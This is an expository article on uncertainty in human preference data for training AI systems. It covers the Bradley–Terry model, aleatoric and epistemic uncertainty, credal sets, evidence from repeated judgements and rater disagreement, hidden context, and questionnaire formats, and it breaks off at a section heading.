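# Uncertainty in human preference data and the use of imprecise probability

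## Preference data and what can be uncertain about them

Preference data are records of what people chose, ranked or rated, which researchers use as evidence of what those people want. Psychologists have worked with such records since at least 1927, when L. L. Thurstone gave a mathematical treatment of paired comparisons, and economists and market researchers use them too. More recently, developers have used them to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer shows people two replies to the same request, asks which is better, and adjusts the system to produce more replies of the sort people pick.

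An entry in a preference dataset usually contains a request, the reply that a person preferred and the reply that they rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists rankings of several replies, numerical ratings and written critiques as alternatives to pairs. It attributes the popularity of pairs to their simplicity and their easy fit with statistical models of choice. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise choices, so models built for pairs can use it. Ratings are harder to combine because one person's four out of five may be another's three.

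The idea that choices are evidence of preferences comes from economics. If people act to get what they prefer, an observer can infer their preferences from their actions, and economists call these revealed preferences. Because people don't always act this way, models need to allow for error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. Here $U$ is the option's expected utility (how good the person can expect it to be, by their own standards) and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person acts on it. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

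A preference only ranks one option above another, so the analyst has to infer the intention behind it, meaning what the person wants to bring about. Someone may prefer the shorter of two replies to save time or to avoid padding. Tan and colleagues, who think that AI research relies too heavily on preferences, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which adds another step to the inference. The intention is also harder to infer because people judge under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable judges may disagree, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, a judge may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

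### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to get from pairwise choices to an estimate is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score $\theta$, a real number that nobody observes directly, and sets the probability that a person picks A over B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

The scores represent how strongly people favour each option. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves these chances unchanged. For this reason, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a neural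 network called a reward model supplies the scores. Developers train it to score preferred replies above rejected ones.

The randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula can be interpreted in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats each option as having a fixed strength, which the observed choices reflect with noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a similar derivation, which obtains the formula by adding noise from a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one) to the difference between two fixed quality scores. Economists tend to attribute the noise to the chooser. In the random-utility account set out in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), a person's perceived utility for each option is its score plus a fresh random disturbance, and the person chooses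 the option with the highest perceived utility at that moment. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, their difference is logistic, so both interpretations lead to the same formula and no set of choices can distinguish them.

With two options, Boltzmann rationality reduces to Bradley–Terry with $\theta = \beta U$, so the choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap in utility. Someone who cares a great deal about the difference but answers carelessly can therefore be indistinguishable from someone who cares little but answers carefully.

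None of these accounts is guaranteed to be true of people. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes which process generates human choices as "essentially an empirical question". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends the model because it provides a simple training objective, but cautions that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are single numbers.

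### Ten answers and three populations

Suppose that ten people each compare answer A with answer B once, and seven choose A. The Bradley–Terry scores that make this record most probable give A a 70% chance of winning, which means a lead of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. At least three quite different populations could have produced the record:

- **(a)** Each person picks A 70% of the time. Everyone leans towards A, and everyone wavers.
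- **(b)** Seven people always pick A and three always pick B. Nobody wavers.
- **(c)** Nobody can rank the two. Each person picks A 70% of the time because of an irrelevant cue, such as the order in which the answers appear.

In population (c), suppose that A is the warmer answer and B the more exact one, and that the people asked have no way of weighing warmth against exactness. They neither prefer one answer nor find the two equally good, a state that philosophers and economists call incomparability. They still have to choose one. Suppose also that A appears first on every screen and that people with no other basis for choosing pick the first answer seven times in ten. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) list this primacy effect among the survey errors that a larger sample does not fix.

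The seven-to-three count does little to distinguish the populations. In (a) and (c), about 27% of groups of ten would split this way. In (b), the split is certain if the ten are the whole population. If they are a random sample from a large crowd with the same proportions, the probability is again about 27%, and even asking ten thousand people from that crowd once each would not separate (b) from the other two.

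Yet the lead of 0.85 means something different in each case. In (a) it accurately describes every person in the group. In (b) it describes no one, because the real rates are 100% and 0%, and a system that always gives answer A will disappoint the same three people every time. In (c) it comes from the cue on the screen. The model cannot represent people who are unable to rank the options. The closest it can get is equal scores, which would predict an even split, but the cue has pushed the data away from that.

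Some statisticians do model these differences. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents separate models for random noise in a person's judgement, for a limit on how finely a person can tell options apart, and for several conflicting utilities. These roughly correspond to (a), (c) and (b) respectively. The second model covers a person who can't see the difference between two answers, whereas in (c) the person sees it clearly but can't weigh it. The conflicting utilities in the third model belong to one person, whereas the conflict in (b) is between people.

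### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Risk analysts, who estimate such things as the chance that a dam or a reactor fails, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty long before machine learning researchers did. Aleatoric uncertainty (which they often call "aleatory") comes from variation in what is being studied, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. An early large application of this distinction was the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a United States repository for nuclear waste. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts classified possible disruptions to the site over 10,000 years as aleatoric and their imprecise knowledge of many of the calculation's inputs as epistemic.

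Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave the distinction a pragmatic form that many later writers cite. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, cite them and a 1996 work by Hora, and apply the distinction to learning algorithms. In their example, uncertainty about whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

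Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. Wind varies by nature, but engineers know its long-run statistics only through historical records, so their description of the variation is also uncertain and improves as the records grow. The same is true of the ten answers. If population (a) is the true one, the next person's answer is subject to aleatory uncertainty, however many people have already answered. The 70% figure is an estimate, which becomes more precise with more answers. An exact 95% confidence interval, the range of rates that a standard statistical test would not reject, runs from about 35% to 93% after seven choices out of ten, and from about 67% to 73% after 700 out of 1,000.

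Whether the disagreement in population (b) counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. An analyst who treats the ten people as interchangeable will class it as aleatoric, which fits the usage of risk analysts such as Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), who describe aleatory uncertainty as variation in large populations. An analyst who also records who gave each answer may learn that seven people always choose A and three always choose B, and then little randomness remains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point with two classes of objects that overlap when only one feature of each object is known and separate cleanly when a second is added. But the richer model needs more data to fit, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty it removes is replaced by epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies panel that reviewed methods for estimating earthquake hazard likewise accepted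 that the classification depends on the model of earthquakes and ground motion.

People often use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" loosely. According to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, their meanings seem agreed but tend to become vague when practitioners apply them to particular problems. It is safest to name the model when using either word. The distinction does not always matter for action. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that an agent who must decide at once may not need to know the source of its uncertainty, but the source matters when the agent can wait, decline or look for more information.

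### Known and unknown unknowns

A second distinction is between known unknowns, which the model includes as uncertain, and unknown unknowns, which are possibilities missing from the model that nobody has given any kind of probability.

Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be known or unknown unknowns. Suppose the analyst of the ten answers uses the plain Bradley–Terry model. The next person's choice is aleatoric and the size of A's lead is epistemic, and both are known unknowns because the model represents them. It doesn't represent the effect of screen order. If the truth is population (c) and the analyst has never considered order, then order is an unknown unknown, and the interval around 70% will shrink as answers come in without accounting for it. Adding a term for order would make it a known unknown of the epistemic kind. Chance events can also be missing from a model. Hüllermeier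 and Waegeman imagine a coin-tossing game in which a new rule suddenly makes "invalid" a possible result. Whether a given toss is invalid might be as random as heads or tails, but a model with only two outcomes can't represent it.

More data reduces uncertainty about a given model's parameters, but not necessarily about whether it is the right kind of model. They call this missing part very difficult to capture, let alone quantify, because the analyst would need a collection of rival kinds of model and a way to represent uncertainty among them. Most inference therefore proceeds as if the model were correct and accepts the risk of misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters describes the truth.

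Rodemann and colleagues apply the pair to preference data in a position paper that argues more broadly against training AI systems on observed human behaviour. They write that statistical remedies for biased samples deal with the known epistemic uncertainties about a population but may leave many other sources of uncertainty unaddressed, especially in preference data, through which researchers try to measure intentions. (Their "known unknowns" are only epistemic, whereas the definition above also includes aleatoric uncertainty.) They do not measure how much uncertainty remains unaddressed, but their claim is plausible because the remedies typically rest on an added assumption, such as the absence of hidden factors that distort the comparison. Such an assumption removes a possibility from the model without testing whether it is real.

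### Credal sets and lower and upper probabilities

Known unknowns can be represented in more than one way. One is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that all remain candidates. If we know only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, its credal set contains every distribution that gives heads a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Theorists usually require a credal set to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The coin's set meets both conditions.

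The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives to it, and the upper probability is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(E) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} P(E), \qquad \overline{P}(E) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} P(E),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the credal set. Heads has lower probability 0.4 and upper probability 0.6, and so does tails. The two lower probabilities add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the room left by ignorance of the coin. The bounds need not come from the ends of the range. If the same coin lands twice, the chance of one head and one tail is 48% for a coin at either extreme and 50% for a fair one, so the upper probability comes from the middle of the set.

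Imprecise probability, a term from a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley, covers methods that express uncertainty with sets or intervals of probabilities. The usual Bayesian alternative is a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the candidate probabilities. It might, for example, make a 50% chance of heads twice as credible as a 41% chance. A credal set gives no such weights to the probabilities it contains, and statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether that is a strength or a defect.

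For the ten answers, an analyst could keep every rate in the confidence interval as a candidate, which gives "the next person picks A" a lower probability of about 0.35 and an upper probability of about 0.93. The interval is wide because ten answers are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Its width doesn't indicate which type of population is the true one, because crowds of types (a), (b) and (c) can all have an overall rate of 70% and so correspond to the same candidate distribution. To distinguish them, the candidate distributions would have to describe more than the next answer, such as who gives it and in what order the options appeared. An outcome that nobody listed is missing from every candidate distribution, however wide the set, just as no distribution in the coin's set includes an invalid toss.

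## Finding out which kinds of uncertainty a dataset contains

A seven-to-three split in the answers fits all three populations because each person answered only once. To tell the populations apart, an analyst can ask the same people again, ask more people, collect answers about more pairs, or record more about the circumstances in which people answer. It makes sense to try these in roughly that order, because repeating a question needs no new material, whereas recording circumstances requires some idea of which ones matter.

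### Asking the same person again

In population (a), a person who picks A 70% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. In population (b), everyone gives the same answer twice. Asking ten people twice is enough to tell the populations apart, because the chance that ten members of population (a) all repeat their answers is about 0.4%.

Repeating a question with the answers in the same order doesn't distinguish population (c) from (a). People in (c) pick the first answer on the screen 70% of the time, so they give the same answer twice 58% of the time, as people in (a) do. An analyst who suspects that screen order matters can swap it the second time. People in (c) will then give the same answer twice only 42% of the time, while the figures for (a) and (b) won't change. The table gives the chance that two answers agree, assuming a large crowd and that people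 don't remember their earlier answers.

| | (a) everyone wavers | (b) seven in ten always pick A | (c) nobody can rank them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same order | 58% | 100% | 58% |
| Same person, order swapped | 58% | 100% | 42% |
| Two different people, same order | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Swapping the order of the options only works if people who can't rank them choose by order. They might instead follow another fixed rule, such as always picking the shorter answer, and would then make the same choice every time, like a member of (b). Letting people say that they cannot compare the options is a more direct test, but it changes the question people are asked.

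Few public datasets contain repeated questions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two AI models. Among pairs of models with plenty of votes, over 99.9% of the combinations of model pair and request have a single vote. Having one vote for each combination is good for estimating which model wins more often, because the votes are nearly independent, but it leaves no way to check whether anyone would vote the same way again.

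People have often changed their answers when researchers repeated questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to requests they had previously made to ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal details about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. People who each gave their usual answer 80% of the time would produce this figure, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The 80% estimate is rough because participants could also answer "about the same" on their return, which counted as a change.

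Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better", so the researchers trained and tested their model only on the "much better" answers. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a gap in this direction, because a bigger difference in scores makes the same choice more likely next time. But with 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap this large.

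In a larger test, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six scenarios that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to stop people recognising the repeats. The 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their response to a repeated scenario about 6–20% of the time. They did so more often when the choice was harder, with several features favouring each patient.

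These percentages look lower than the 32% in the memory study because Keswani and colleagues count how often a person departs from their usual answer. Someone who departs 20% of the time would give different answers on two showings 32% of the time, so the least stable scenarios are about as unstable as the pairs in the memory study. Even someone who flipped a coin each time would depart from their own majority answer only about 34% of the time on average over six showings. Only 404 of the 1,410 people who started the study stayed and passed the attention checks, so they were probably more careful than most.

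A changed answer may be noise, or the person may have changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues found some participants who took fewer features into account as the sessions went on, and others whose changes looked random. Repeating scenarios both within and between sessions, as they did, can help to separate the two. People who have changed their minds should answer consistently within a session but differently between sessions, while careless people will be inconsistent both within and between sessions. Repeating scenarios can't settle which answer a system should then follow, because that is a moral question. Keswani and colleagues think the choice depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was merely tired or distracted.

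Some answers may express no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer given without holding an opinion. They distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, from errors caused by the task itself, and from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, they found one person who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

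They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also classify cases partly by content, calling an answer a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting. So it is not surprising that all the inconsistencies they found on generic content were non-attitudes.

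They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful requests are. When requests were reworded without changing their meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias and not just noise that averages out. Inconsistency may partly be an effect of the scale, though, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering such raters produces a better reward model.

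Raters can answer consistently but interpret the question differently from how the researcher meant it. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for finding these differences, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the instructions.

### Asking more people

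Asking more people once each doesn't separate the three populations, because two strangers agree 58% of the time in all of them. That rate is still a useful baseline. If people give the same answer when asked again much more often than they agree with each other, the excess comes from lasting differences between them, as in (b).

There is more data on disagreement between people than on repeated judgements by the same person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed two datasets that developers use to train AI systems. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of replies, and they disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply in about 12,000 pairs, and their scores implied a disagreement in 24%. Neither figure includes pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.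 Agreement between raters was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements, often several to a pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Requests that could reasonably mean two things contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes.

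Zhang and colleagues found evidence that people had sensible reasons to disagree. But a rater might favour long replies one day and short ones the next, and without repeated judgements from the same raters, they can't separate stable preferences from changing ones.

Developers lose the distinction when they take a majority vote before training, because a seven-to-three split in favour of reply A becomes a single vote for A. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models trained this way scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this.

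### Collecting more pairs

Asking people to judge more pairs can show whether their choices are consistent. If the three people who picked the exact answer over the warm one also prefer exact answers in other pairs, their choice looks like a stable taste. The kidney study used 60 comparisons per session for a similar purpose. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant in each session, and found that models for the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

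More pairs also reduce epistemic uncertainty about options that nobody has compared yet. Since answers cost money, it would help to know in advance whether more of them will make a difference. The usual tool for this is a calculation based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a choice between two options, where one has probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

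It is 1 when the options are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose that an analyst has several candidate models that all fit the data, and that model $m$ gives A a probability of $p_m$. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

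where $M$ is the number of models and $\bar p$ is the average of their predictions. Analysts read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. The reasoning, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets it out, is that settling on a single model removes the doubt about which model is right, so any uncertainty left in its predictions must be aleatoric. The disagreement is then the epistemic part.

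If two models predict that A is preferred with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average prediction is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropies of the two separate predictions are 0.47 and 1 bits, which average to 0.73, and the remaining 0.15 bits is disagreement between the models. If both models had predicted 0.7, the total would still be 0.88 bits, but the disagreement would be zero. An analyst would collect more data in the first case but not in the second.

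In practice, developers often produce the candidates by training a neural network several times from different random starting points. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) use disagreement among three reward models this way in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, but they concede that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to distinguish.

### Criticisms of the entropy calculation

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic parts measure what people take them to measure. In one of their examples, a learner knows nothing about a probability and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally credible. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which the calculation counts 0.72 as aleatoric and 0.28 as epistemic. For preference data, the calculation would attribute most of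 the uncertainty to variation among people before any of them had been asked a question. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner who knows that the probability is either 0 or 1 but not which. That learner knows more than the first, so Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the measure captures conflict between candidate probabilities better than it captures ignorance.

The measure is still useful for choosing which question to ask next, the purpose researchers proposed it for in 2011. If everyone agrees about A and B but the analyst doesn't know which one they prefer, a single answer settles the matter, so a high value correctly marks the question as worth asking. The measure seems much less suitable for reporting how little someone knows.

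Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. At the start of learning, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their highest. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome really is random. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that this difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

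Their experiments partly support this. They trained image classifiers on growing shares of a dataset, from 1% to all of it. More training data doesn't make the images less ambiguous, so the aleatoric estimate should not fall, but it did in three of four cases. In another test, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. For one type of classifier, nearly all of the extra uncertainty was measured as lack of knowledge, while for another it was split between the two kinds. The estimates of total uncertainty were fairly sensible throughout. The experiments used images rather than preferences, but the calculation is the same, and a preference dataset rarely has a known answer to check it against.

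Another problem is that aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model, as population (b) showed, even though people often call it "irreducible". Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this explicit in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. When a small language model was unsure of the next word, they checked whether a much larger one was confident. If it was, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, and otherwise as roughly aleatoric. An even larger model would presumably move some words from the aleatoric group to the epistemic one.

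The entropy calculation also depends on whether the models take into account who is answering. Given enough data, all 0.88 bits in population (b) count as chance if the models ignore who is answering, and none do if the models include names and each person has answered more than once. In population (a), the average entropy stays at 0.88 bits with or without names.

Recent responses to these problems differ. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), some researchers list properties that a good measure should have and look for one that satisfies them. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue for other ways of classifying uncertainty, while Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the two-way split and attribute the problems to the mathematical tools. Bickford-Smith and colleagues (2025) start from decisions and equate uncertainty with the smallest loss an agent can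 expect, given its beliefs.

Alamri and colleagues take up the last idea. In their view, researchers do not need to argue over definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because both follow from the choice of a loss function, which is a rule for penalising wrong predictions. They require a rule under which an agent does best by reporting what it believes. They then calculate the penalty that the true probabilities would receive if outcomes followed the model's beliefs, and average it over the candidate models. This average splits into three parts:

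$$\text{expected subjective risk} = \text{bias} + \text{epistemic} + \text{aleatoric}.$$

With a logarithmic penalty, the epistemic and aleatoric parts are exactly the two terms of the entropy calculation. With squared error, the predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 give an aleatoric part of 0.17 and an epistemic part of 0.04, so the epistemic share is 19%, compared with 17% under entropy. The shares differ because the two measures penalise mistakes differently, and neither is wrong.

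The bias term measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. Suppose two models have learned from population (c) that people pick A 70% of the time, and someone then reverses the screen order, so the true rate becomes 30%. The models still agree perfectly, so their epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the bias is 0.49 bits. Alamri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate this term without knowing the truth. Their account explains why the measures differ but leaves the choice of penalty to the analyst, and it doesn't address the complaint that disagreement is a poor measure of ignorance.

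### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's answers but is not part of the model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or which instructions the rater received. Screen order in population (c) and the names in population (b) are both examples.

In their main example, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else. Suppose 80% of users are in this position and each loses 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. The average benefit is then 1.2 units per user. But only 20% choose the information,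 so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 below the alternative, and the company trains the assistant to leave it out. This happens because the answers record which option each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, in such cases, a model with a single score per option learns to rank the options by Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. This result assumes unlimited answers, with every pair of options equally represented. The name "Borda count" comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks lower.

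This means that collecting more pairs can reverse the model's ranking even if no one changes their mind. Suppose the analyst adds answers C and D for population (b). The seven people who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the other three rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others 70% of the time. B beats A only 30% of the time but always beats C and D, so its average is about 77% and the model ranks it first, although seven people in ten prefer A to B. The seven could return A to first place by pretending to like B least, which illustrates another of the paper's points, that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

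If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently, the single scores still rank the options by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They do not claim that average benefit is always the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

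One way to detect hidden context is to train a model that gives each option a probability distribution over possible scores. These distributions are used to calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the options themselves explain. The remaining share, $1 - r^2$, is attributed to hidden context.

One test of the method used HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected in two parts. Raters picked the more helpful reply for one part and the less harmful reply for the other. One version of the model gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined without labels showing which part each comparison came from. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave the lowest $r^2$ for the combined data, as expected, but their values differ so much on the same data that $r^2$ is better for comparing datasets than as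 an absolute measure.

The missing label had practical effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained ordinary single-score models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests meant to trick an AI system into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. But the harmlessness model was no use for ordinary requests, because it picked the more helpful reply only about half the time.

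A low $r^2$ does not identify the missing fact, which the researchers knew in this test because they had removed it. Random error would also lower $r^2$, since they count a person's own inconsistency as hidden context. This method therefore could not distinguish populations (a) and (b) if nobody recorded names, and the analyst would have to ask the same people again.

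## Choosing which answers people may give

Asking people again doesn't help if the questionnaire leaves out the answer they want to give. The members of population (c) can't weigh A's warmth against B's exactness. If they may answer only "A" or "B", researchers will record ten choices, and the data won't show that these people couldn't compare the two. Researchers can choose among four main formats, and each one discards some information.

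| Format | Possible answers | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A, or B | A direction from every person | Whether the person could rank the options |
| Choice with a tie | A, B, or "equally good" | That some people see nothing to choose between | Whether a tie means equal value or no way to compare |
| Choice with "I cannot compare these" | A, B, "equally good", or "cannot compare" | That some people have no ranking | Any lean the person would have shown under pressure |
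| Naming a set | Any group of options | Every option still in the running | Why the person named more than one |

With two options, letting people name a set instead of forcing them to choose the best one adds only the answer "both". With four options, it raises the number of possible answers from four to 15.

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties decades ago. In the version that Davidson published in 1970, the probability of a tie is

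$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\, e^{(\theta_A+\theta_B)/2}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B} + \delta\, e^{(\theta_A+\theta_B)/2}},$$

where $\delta$ measures how readily people declare ties. If $\delta = 1$, people tie a third of the time when the scores are equal, about 24% of the time when one option leads by 2, and 12% when it leads by 4. A learner using this model therefore takes a tie as evidence that the scores are close. That is right for people who find the options equally good. For population (c) it leads to the false prediction that a slightly warmer version of A would start to win.

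A score difference can be zero because the reasons on both sides are strong or because there are hardly any. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call the first state conflict and the second indifference, and illustrate them with a runaway trolley. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers is in conflict, while someone who must choose between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent. Flanigan and Si's model keeps the two states distinct by adding up the weighted reasons for each option separately. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the totals, so it would treat 10 against 10 the same as 0 against 0.

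### When people can't tell the options apart

A person may also fail to choose because the options are too close to tell apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) presents two models of this limited discernment, one for each of two answer formats.

The model for forced choice is the economists' random-utility account, except that the errors in the person's perception of the utilities $\nu(A)$ and $\nu(B)$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of the Gumbel distribution. This gives

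$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\nu(A) - \nu(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the errors on the two options combine. With $\sigma = 1$ and a utility gap of 0.5, the person picks the better option only 64% of the time. The figure rises to 76% for a gap of 1 and 92% for a gap of 2.

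The model for set-valued answers has no randomness. The person names the better option if the gap exceeds $\sigma$ and otherwise names both:

$$C(\{A,B\}) = \begin{cases} \{A\} & \text{if } \nu(A) > \nu(B) + \sigma,\\ \{B\} & \text{if } \nu(B) > \nu(A) + \sigma,\\ \{A,B\} & \text{if } |\nu(A)-\nu(B)| \le \sigma. \end{cases}$$

At a gap of 0.5, this person always answers "both". Benavoli and colleagues interpret the forced-choice formula as describing what happens when such a person has to pick one, and conclude that forcing the choice puts errors into the data. But the two models don't match exactly. At a gap of 1.1, the person always names the better option under the set-valued rule but picks the worse one 22% of the time under the forced-choice formula. $\sigma$ is the size of an error in the forced-choice model and a threshold in the set-valued one, so an estimate of it from forced choices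 doesn't carry over directly to the set-valued format.

The set-valued rule also shows why an analyst shouldn't treat "both" as meaning that two options have equal utility. Suppose three options have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, with $\sigma = 1$. The person answers "both" when comparing the middle option with either of the others, because they can't detect a difference of 0.8. But they prefer the highest option to the lowest, because they can detect a difference of 1.6.

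Forced choice has an advantage when two options are nearly equal. If people pick the better option 64% of the time, a hundred independent answers will almost always produce a majority for it. A hundred answers of "both" show only that the gap is at most $\sigma$, not which option is ahead. The noisy forced choices are therefore more useful to someone who wants to rank the two options and is sure that one of them really is better for these people. That certainty is missing in population (c).

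### Indifference, limited discernment and competing aims

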